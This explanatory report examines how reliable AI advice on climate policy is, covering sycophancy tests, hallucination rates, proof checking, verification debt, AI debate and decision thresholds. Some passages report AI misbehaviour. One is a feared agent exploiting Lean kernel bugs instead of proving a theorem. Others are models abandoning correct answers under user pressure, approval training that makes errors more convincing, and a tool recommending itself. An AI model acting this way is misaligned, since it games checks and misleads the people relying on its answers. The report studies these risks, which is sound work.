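UN News calls the models in the UNESCO study "leading" but doesn't name them. The study was published in November 2026, so it is unlikely to cover models released that autumn, and the models in CLINB and EcoEval are more than a year old. AI reasoning has been improving quickly, so the score on combining policies may be the first to go out of date.

Sycophancy is harder to predict, because it depends on a model's training as well as its capability. Koneru and colleagues found that in some model families, larger models were not always better at resisting pressure. Rankings also change from test to test. In EcoEval, Claude 4 Sonnet gave in rather easily to a user's reply, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most resistant models overall. Stuff reported that when other researchers tried to talk chatbots into falsehoods about films and novels, Claude resisted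 best and Gemini was well behind.

A single model's behaviour may also change over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of harmful chatbot behaviour, tested one model twice through the same API, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. A public body that chooses a chatbot based on a published score would need to repeat the test on the version it uses, and again after each update.

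### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

There are more recent figures for a related habit, guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the company counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The company calls this the "hallucination rate". It published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) and the figures for the other three models in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026).

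The last two columns in this table show what each rate would mean if all four models knew the answers to 70 of 100 questions. That number is hypothetical, and the models' real knowledge differs.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Chance that an answer it gives is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 18 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 15 | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 3 | 95% |
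| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1 | 98% |

All four would have the same accuracy, 70%. But a user of the first would get a wrong answer about one time in five, with no sign that it was wrong. A user of the last would get a wrong answer about one time in 60 and "I don't know" 29 times in 100, and could take those 29 questions to a person or a library.

How often a model guesses can matter more than a sizeable difference in knowledge. Suppose one model can correctly answer 80 questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest as often as GPT-6.2 Astra does, while another can correctly answer only 60 and guesses as often as Gemini 4 Argon. The answers they give would be right 87% and 97% of the time, respectively. Someone who can't check the answers might well prefer the second model.

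A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model good, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. A cautious model may also decline questions it would have got right, so its accuracy matters as well as how often it guesses. AA-Omniscience isn't a climate test, and the rates could be different for questions about sea level or carbon prices. More caution wouldn't cure sycophancy either, because the models in the UNESCO study gave the right answer before they dropped it.

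Ordinary marking encourages guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model loses nothing by guessing and sometimes gains a point. A test can reduce that incentive by taking points off for errors. If an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. If an error loses nine times as many, the model has to be more than 90% sure. The penalty should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies by decision.

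The models that picked an answer to each of the 656 policy questions scored 33.8%. A model that instead said each time that it would need to run a simulation first would have scored zero under ordinary marking, but a minister choosing between two policy packages would have been better off with it.

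## How an AI-generated answer can be checked

UNESCO's researchers could mark answers to 656 policy questions because the En-ROADS simulator supplied a reference answer to each. A minister who asks an AI system for a climate plan has no reference answer and has to use whatever check is possible for that question. This table lists the main checks, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | Who or what does it | How long it takes | Errors that can pass |
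|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer, after people agree on the statement | Hours to weeks | A theorem that isn't the one people meant |
| Experiment | A laboratory, a trial or a meter | Days to years | Misread results, or conditions unlike real use |
| Forecast that comes due | Anyone who compares it with events | Until the date it describes | A lucky guess, or a method that fails later |
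| Repeating an analysis | A second analyst | Hours to months | Mistakes in data or assumptions that both analysts share |
| Expert review | A few specialists | Days to years | Subtle flaws, and beliefs the whole field shares |
| No agreed test | Nobody can settle it | No end point | Anything that sounds right |

A climate plan usually needs several kinds of check. If the plan is to replace gas boilers with heat pumps, an engineer can test the pumps and a grid operator can compare the forecast of next winter's electricity demand with actual demand, but no test will show whether the plan divides its costs fairly.

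### Formal proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

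In a formal proof, every step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them breaks a rule, no matter who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks. People used to write such proofs by hand, which was very slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

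The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs this year, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked. As a precaution, the Lean community runs important proofs through several checkers by different programmers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers it used on the Riemann proof come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files, run on a university's computers, finished with no errors.

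All these programs check that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how far to trust such proofs, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A version about "natural numbers" looks the same, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the program will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

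A reader may also overestimate how much the computer has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena, though OpenAI never said that it did.

The Riemann proof took only a day to certify partly because experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's library. The checkers only had to confirm that Alpöge had proved that statement, which they did with two comparison tools.

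Checking OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, needed more human judgement. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, and that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, a fault that proof checkers do not detect. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee released the Lean proof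 on 10 November, about two weeks after OpenAI announced the result.

People may accept a proof long before they understand it. Two days after the Riemann proof came out, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide for human readers, but the guide relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) expect that understanding the proof may take years. Mathematicians can safely use a theorem in the meantime, but a government that raises fuel taxes has to explain its reasons straight away.

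Very little of the climate problem can be formally proved. A mathematician could prove that each country in the ten-country game does better by not cutting its emissions, but the proof would not show whether real countries face the costs and benefits that the game assumes. Somebody has to measure those costs and benefits to find out.

### Experiment

An experiment can test a claim, but people or software still have to interpret the result. The best-known dispute over AI and new materials was about how to interpret experimental results.

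In November 2023, Gerbrand Ceder's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Software chose the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An X-ray machine recorded each product's scattering pattern, and a machine-learning model judged whether it matched the target compound.

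Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days. Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues then reanalysed the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was disorder. The computer predictions gave each kind of metal atom its own place in the crystal, but in many real compounds two metals share the same places at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns. The critics judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

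Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but defended the A-Lab as a demonstration that a machine could plan and carry out syntheses by itself. In their paper, published in *PRX Energy* in March 2024, the critics called for more reliable automatic analysis of X-ray patterns and for predictions that account for disorder.

In most of these attempts the robots had made something, but there was dispute over what it was and whether it was new. Whether a material is new depends on what other chemists have done as well as on the sample. An experiment is most useful as a check when it measures what the user cares about. A battery company would have less difficulty, for example, because it could put the material in a battery and measure how much charge it held.

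### Forecasts that come due

Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the forecast's squared error, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that next year will be warmer than this one. If it is warmer, the model scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If not, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

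The score rewards honesty about uncertainty. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates and says 90% can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this score to compare AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its test, ForecastBench, asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have read the answers. In October 2025 the institute scored superforecasters at 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. It projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If that trend held, the best models are now about level with superforecasters,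 although a projection is weaker evidence than a measured score.

Detecting an average gap of 0.02 between two forecasters' scores takes many questions. If the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the forecasters would need to answer about 225 questions before the average gap was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

Nobody can check a forecast of warming in 2100 against the outcome in time to guide today's decisions. Even in 2100 there will be only one result, too few to tell a good method from a lucky one. The world will also follow only one emissions path, so nobody can ever directly check projections that assumed a different one.

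Researchers can check a projection by scoring older ones that used similar methods. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. This is good evidence for physics-based models, but it took decades to collect.

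No language model has a forecasting record that spans decades, and testing one on past events proves little if its training data describes them. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests training models only on text from before a fixed date. A model trained on text up to 1990 could forecast 2020, and researchers could score the forecast immediately. They would still have to assume that a method that worked for those 30 years would work in a much warmer world.

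### Repeating an analysis

Many answers about climate policy come from statistical analysis of past data. Another analyst can check such an answer by rerunning the code, or by reanalyzing the data with different analytical choices.

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that climate change would leave average incomes 19% lower by mid-century than they would otherwise be. Other economists found that the data for Uzbekistan were faulty. When they reran the analysis without that one country, the estimated loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Their criticism appeared in August 2025, and *Nature* retracted the paper that December.

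The economists found the fault because they had the data and tried leaving countries out one at a time. Rerunning the original code on the original data would have produced the same answer. AI agents can now do this kind of work in hours and try many more versions of an analysis, but they would all repeat an error if they started from the same faulty figures.

### Expert review

When nobody can run a test, specialists can read the argument and look for mistakes. The IPCC relies on this method, and its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew more than 78,000 review comments.

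Even in mathematics, review can leave doubt. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right, but they could not check all of the calculations. Hales then began a formal proof, which took 20 work-years and removed the remaining doubt.

Mathematicians at least agree on what makes a proof valid. In the second round of First Proof, which sets research-level problems for AI systems, referees assessed four teams' answers to ten problems and passed those that needed minor revisions at most. They passed six answers from one team, five from each of two others and one from the last, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). On a problem about lattices, all three referees judged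 two answers flawless and rejected another.

Reviewers of a climate plan are less likely to agree, because an economist, an engineer and an ecologist look for different faults. They may also react to style. In the CLINB study, experts seem to have marked GPT-5 down for terse prose that senior academics later judged better.

### Questions with no agreed test

People can check the arithmetic and facts in an AI-generated answer about climate policy, and whether it states its value judgements. If the answer sets out the best case for degrowth, supporters of degrowth can say whether they recognise their own view. But no check can show that 1% is the right discount rate, or that rich countries should pay for 60% of the world's emissions cuts instead of 40%.

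These checks can expose a bad answer, but two answers that recommend opposite policies could both pass all of them, and choosing between them is then a political decision.

### Verification debt

AI can produce claims much faster than people can check them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote complete research papers for about $15 each and another that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, or less than ten days. If an expert needs six hours to review each paper, reviewing all 100 would take 15 weeks of full-time work.

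*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term *verification debt* for the checking still to be done before people can rely on a result. An unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional, but the debt starts when someone uses it to support another claim or a decision. The faulty income estimate from Potsdam is an example, though AI did not produce it. Before the retraction, a network of central banks had built the estimate into the scenarios that banks use to assess climate risk.

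Suppose AI systems give a ministry 1,000 claims a week, and each takes two hours to check. Checking them all would take 50 people working 40 hours a week. Ten people would check 200 claims a week and leave 800 unchecked. After a year the backlog would be 41,600 claims, which would take one person about 40 years to check.

The ministry only needs to check the claims that would change a decision. If there are only 50 of these among the 1,000, two or three people can check them. But someone has to know which 50 they are, and later reports must not present the unchecked claims as established facts. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a map of which claims depend on which, so that when one is corrected, people can find everything that relies on it.

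Recent evidence suggests that AI-written research needs a lot of checking. For the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine AI agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. An AI judge compared each paper with the agent's code and results, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numbers from 18 of these papers to find out what was going wrong. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but came from the wrong experiment, run or measure.

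A climate analysis could easily contain this kind of error. An agent might run its model for wheat and for maize, then report the 12% loss for maize as the loss for wheat. A program that searched the agent's files for "12%" would find it and approve the claim. In the study, such searches accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

The number of papers that pass also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different AI model judge 30 of them, it passed twice as many as the first judge had. Human authors make mistakes with numbers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study of psychology papers, about half of which contained at least one inconsistent statistic.

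Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to match the words around a number to the right entry in an AI agent's files. It certified 85 numbers, and human reviewers agreed with 78 of those. A language model with the same evidence confirmed more of the genuine numbers, but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The program left about three-quarters of claims uncertified. Most of those turned out to be fine, so a failure to certify means only that a person needs to check the claim.

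If all the ministry's claims were numbers of this kind, the program would certify about 230 of the 1,000. The ministry would need 39 checkers instead of 50, and about 19 bad numbers a week would get through. A certified number can still be wrong, because the program checks where it came from, not whether the experiment was sound.

### Using AI to check AI

AI can also look for flaws in an argument. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a system for finding mistakes in mathematics, found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints without using a formal proof checker. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed them, but that the papers' main conclusions survived revision. So a flaw in an AI's argument is a reason to check again, but doesn't by itself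 show that the answer is wrong.

A review that finds no problems can be even harder to interpret. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and repaired it after OSVerify found an error. Three further reviews by OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex found no problems in the new version, but OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof.

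Several reviews that find no flaws are much weaker evidence that an answer is right if the reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose a proof has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each review has a 50% chance of catching it. If three independent reviewers find no flaw, the chance that there is one falls to 11%. If the three always miss the same flaws, the last two reviews add no information, and the chance falls only to 33%.

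In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that it would be easier to expose a lie than to defend one. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 with questions about stories that only the models could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations that a program had confirmed were in the story, which gave the judges some facts they could rely on.

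Debate also seems to help people judge politically disputed facts. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change with help from either two opposing AI advisers or a single one. People with two advisers were roughly 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate. The researchers could measure this benefit because they knew which claims were true. For a question about 2100, they could measure only which side won the debate, because the correct answer isn't known yet.

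Another approach is to break a claim into parts small enough to check one at a time. This works well when someone can check all the parts. But if an argument has 100 steps, and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%. A checker with time for ten steps, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of including any particular faulty step. Debate can help, because the opposing model can point the judge to the weakest step. It helps less when the argument is so complicated that the opposing model can tell something is wrong but can't say where.

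An answer can also be wrong even when each of its parts is correct. For example, the AI translation of the FESOM2 ocean model lost fresh water even though every piece of code had passed its own test.

### Tools trained without ground truth

Developers can use the same checks to test AI and to train it. For a coding task, they run the model's program and reward the model if the program works. When there is no such test, they often ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. If the raters can't tell which answer is true, they may choose the clearer or more confident one, and the model learns to be clear and confident.

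In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training models on human approval didn't make them more accurate but did make their mistakes more convincing. The researchers knew the correct answers, while the human raters had only a few minutes to judge the models' answers. After this training, raters accepted incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

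Forethought worries that tools built to help people find the truth could become persuasive instead of accurate, perhaps without anyone noticing. This could happen if their training rewards answers that people find helpful. AI may soon do much of the work of developing such tools, so they could improve very quickly at whatever the training rewards. Forethought is least worried about short-term forecasting, where events soon show who was right. Climate policy depends on two kinds of question that worry Forethought more. Conceptual questions worry it most, and it also mentions very long-run forecasts, which have a right answer that nobody can look up yet.

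Replacing human judges with AI judges doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to train the AI judges. Small errors in the first judge could grow as each system trains the next, and Forethought doesn't claim to know how to make them shrink.

It may help to measure an AI tool's persuasiveness separately from its accuracy. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes experiments to find out which kinds of argument, and which ways of dividing up a question, lead people to the truth in areas that are hard to verify. Researchers could ask a tool to argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others, on questions where only the researchers know the answer. If the tool is equally convincing either way, its persuasiveness is no evidence that it is right. If it is much more convincing when it argues for the truth, people have some reason to trust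 it, at least on questions like those in the test.

The timing of such tests matters because people tend to keep using a tool they already trust. Forethought worries that a mediocre tool could become popular early and then recommend itself over better ones. It wants outsiders to be able to inspect how these tools work and measure what they do, so that people can judge conflicting answers by more than which one sounds more convincing.

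## How reliable an answer must be before it is acted on

Checking rarely makes an answer certain, so people have to decide how sure they need to be before acting on it. That depends mostly on how much they would gain if it is right and lose if it is wrong. Being 90% sure is plenty for trying a new thermostat setting, but far from enough for boarding a plane.

### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right. Compared with doing nothing, acting on the answer gains *B* if it is right and loses *H* if it is wrong. On average, acting gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is more than zero when

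*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

This table shows the threshold when a right answer gains 10.

| Loss if the answer is wrong | How likely the answer must be to be right |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 90% |
| 990 | 99% |

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey applies the same reasoning to someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice has an 80% chance of holding. If getting wet would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, the threshold is 50% and the skater should try the ice. If the lake is deep and falling in would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 90% and the skater should stay off, even though the ice is just as likely to hold.

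Even a very unreliable answer can be worth acting on if little is lost when it is wrong. Jeffrey cites Socrates, who argued that people should look for knowledge even if they may never find it. If the knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort, a chance of success as low as one in 1,000 is enough to justify looking. Similarly, a company should spend $10,000 to test a battery material suggested by an AI system if the material has a 1% chance of working and would be worth $10 million.

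### Pilots, reversals and delay

A gambler can limit the risk by making a small bet, but a skater, as Jeffrey points out, can't arrange to fall through the ice only partway. Governments can often limit their risk partly, by trying a policy in one town first or adopting it in a form they can undo.

An AI system might recommend a policy that gains 10 if the advice is right and loses 90 if it is wrong. If the advice has an 80% chance of being right, adopting the policy everywhere would lose 10 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90). A pilot that costs 1 and always shows whether the policy works would turn that into an average gain of 7, because the government would go ahead only if the policy worked. Even if the pilot wrongly passed 5% of bad policies and failed 5% of good ones, the average gain would be 5.7.

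Being able to undo a policy reduces the possible loss. If the government noticed a failure early and lost 10 instead of 90, the threshold would fall from 90% to 50%. If it noticed only half of failures in time, the average loss would be 50 and the threshold 83%.

Harm from delay can also lower the threshold. Suppose the problem gets worse while the government does nothing, so that acting on good advice is worth 30 instead of 10. The threshold falls to 75%, and with an 80% chance of being right, adopting the policy at once gains 6 on average. A quick, accurate pilot would still do better. But if the pilot took so long that only 5 of the 30 remained by the end, it would gain 3, and the government should skip it.

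### A building rule and particles in the stratosphere

In an invented example, an AI system predicts that if a government requires better insulation in new buildings, each year's new buildings will save $10 million more in energy than the insulation costs. If the system is wrong, the insulation will cost $10 million more than it saves. A government that keeps the rule for 20 years regardless will gain or lose $200 million, so the rule is worth adopting only if the prediction is more than 50% likely to be right. If the government checks energy bills and repeals a failed rule after three years, it can lose only $30 million, and the threshold drops to 13%. If the check has an even chance of missing a failure, the threshold is 37%.

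Builders know what insulation costs, and the government can look up today's energy prices, but the energy savings are less certain. In 2018 Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram reported that engineering models had predicted more than three times the savings that low-income households in Michigan actually made from efficiency upgrades. But Grant Jacobsen and Matthew Kotchen found in 2013 that a stricter building code in Florida had cut electricity use by about 4% and gas use by about 6%. An AI system that learned from the engineering models might overestimate savings too, so the government should check households' actual energy bills. People also disagree about how much avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth, but the rule might pay for itself even without counting that benefit.

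*Stratospheric aerosol injection* is a much harder case. Aircraft would spray reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Scientists are confident that this would cool the planet, because particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Those from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled it by up to about 0.5 °C for a year or two. Spraying would also be cheap. In 2020 Wake Smith estimated that it would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided.

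The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as greenhouse gas levels stayed high. If a war or political crisis stopped the flights, much of the warming the particles had offset would return within a decade or two. If they had offset 1 °C, the planet would warm by roughly 0.5–1 °C a decade, two to four times today's rate, leaving people and ecosystems little time to adapt.

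Repealing the insulation rule doesn't become riskier over time, but suddenly stopping injection does more damage the longer the programme has run. A government could start small, adding 0.05 °C of cooling each year. Stopping after a year would do almost no harm, but nobody could yet tell whether the programme was working, because the global temperature naturally varies by around 0.1 °C from year to year. Once the cooling was large enough to measure clearly, a sudden stop would be more dangerous, so the government would have to phase the programme out slowly. Small experiments could test the sprayers, but Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that only a large programme lasting about a decade could reveal the effect on the climate.

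Researchers disagree about how likely a sudden stop is. In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that countries could guard against one fairly easily, because they would have several months to resume the flights before temperatures rose much. Researchers also disagree about how injection would change rainfall in particular regions and about whether the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

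Suppose an AI system concludes that stratospheric aerosol injection would do more good than harm, and has a 95% chance of being right. That is enough to act on if being wrong would do nine times as much harm as being right would do good, but not if it would do 99 times as much. The ratio depends partly on the alternative, since a world heading for 4 °C of warming has more to gain from injection than one heading for 2 °C. It also depends on how to weigh a benefit to one country against a failed monsoon in another, which a more accurate AI system can't settle.

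If nobody can justify a probability, governments could use the *minimax* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thinks this rule is far too pessimistic for general use, because it treats nature as an opponent trying to harm us. He accepts that some situations call for that much caution, but says we lack an account of which ones. The rule may not settle this case, because people can disagree about which outcome is worst. Someone who thinks it is a sudden stop to injection will reject injection, while someone who thinks it is extreme warming without injection may want to go ahead.

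### Who decides how sure is sure enough?

In these examples, the adviser supplies a probability and the government supplies the values. Some philosophers doubt that the two jobs can be separated, because of *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

Richard Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. He points out that we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work, and that being objective includes being precise about those judgements.

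Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extends the argument to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists looking at slides of rat liver had to decide whether borderline samples showed tumours. Counting them as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous and could lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out could lead to more cancers. Douglas argues that scientists should consider such consequences whenever they make choices like this.

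Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a test gives a certain probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. It might be high enough for a vet to vaccinate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to vaccinate children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer will be wrong for either the vet or the doctor. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would reject vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each apply their own threshold.

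Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but admitted that the objection was weighty. The objection seems less serious in practice. If an adviser reports 92% when the evidence supports only 88%, the error affects only people whose threshold for acting lies between those numbers. A plain "yes" could mislead everyone whose threshold is above 88%.

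The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended a version of Jeffrey's position that doesn't need exact probabilities. Advisers can instead give a range or state the assumptions behind a conclusion, and Betz offers the IPCC as a model. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to translate its findings for its readers. Steele also argues, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that advisers can't avoid value judgements. For instance, an IPCC author who thinks a probability is about 90% may have to choose between "likely" (at least 66%) and "very likely" (at least 90%). "Likely" risks complacency and "very likely" risks a false alarm, and it is hard to choose without considering which would be worse.

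Jeffrey seems right that advisers should usually report a probability instead of a verdict. But Douglas's point still applies to all the choices made in calculating that probability.

### What this means for an AI adviser

An AI system that answers "yes, this policy works" has applied some standard of evidence, which its developers may never have deliberately chosen. A human adviser usually knows whether a doctor or a vet is asking, but a chatbot may give both the same answer. It therefore has even more reason to report a probability, as Jeffrey recommends, though this helps only if the system is well calibrated.

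A system that raises its standard of evidence without telling the user can also lead the user to a worse decision. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance that a new crop will survive a drought but requires 99%, so it tells a farmer that the crop's survival is "not established". A farmer who needs only 80% would plant the crop if given the estimate, but might not after hearing "not established". If the farmer also allows for the losses from a failed harvest, the system and the farmer have both adjusted for the same risk.

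Douglas's argument applies most clearly to AI agents. An agent analysing climate data might make hundreds of choices about missing values, outliers and statistical methods before it reports a probability. A minister can't approve each choice, but could ask the agent to list the few that changed the result most and identify which kind of mistake each one makes more likely.

Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state value judgements as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages that serve different goals. AI could make this easy. For the insulation rule, a system could calculate the threshold with and without a three-year review, and for several values placed on a tonne of carbon dioxide. The government could then see which of its judgements would change the recommendation.

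### From test results to a probability

To use the threshold, you need the probability that a particular answer is right. A test score alone doesn't give you this, because the probability also depends on what share of the answers were right to begin with.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 policy proposals, and 1 in 100 is sound. A check passes 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones.

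| | Sound | Unsound | Share of proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one check | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| After a second, independent check | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| After a third | 86 | 1 | 99% |

The check seems 95% reliable, but only about 16% of the proposals that pass it are sound, because so few of the original proposals were. If half of the original proposals had been sound, 95% of those that passed would be sound. So a ministry that asks AI for ten times as many ideas may need a stricter check if most of the extra ideas are bad. To raise the share of sound proposals among those that pass to 90%, a single check would have to pass only about one in 1,000 unsound proposals.

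Long chains of reasoning need very reliable steps. In the earlier example of an argument with 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, the chance that every step is correct is only about 37%. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable. The system could also use fewer steps, since ten steps at 99% are all correct about 90% of the time. Or someone could check each step as it is made. Catching and fixing nine out of ten errors would also raise the chance for all 100 steps to about 90%.

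If a system makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen questions, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. A system with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering all 300 correctly. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is 3 divided by the number of questions.

| Error rate to rule out | Questions needed, with no errors |
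|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

A single mistake in 300 test answers raises the upper limit on the estimated error rate to about 1.6%. These tests also need questions with known answers. An energy company could find 3,000 past days on which to test a forecast of electricity demand, but nobody has 3,000 known outcomes of national climate policies.

### When these figures mislead

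A system's record is good evidence of its reliability only under conditions like those in which it was used. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of Ariane 5, a European rocket that destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software included code that had worked well on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. Ariane 5's higher horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside for it. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault. The paper also describes how a face-recognition system with a good record could begin to misidentify people when they put on masks in a pandemic.

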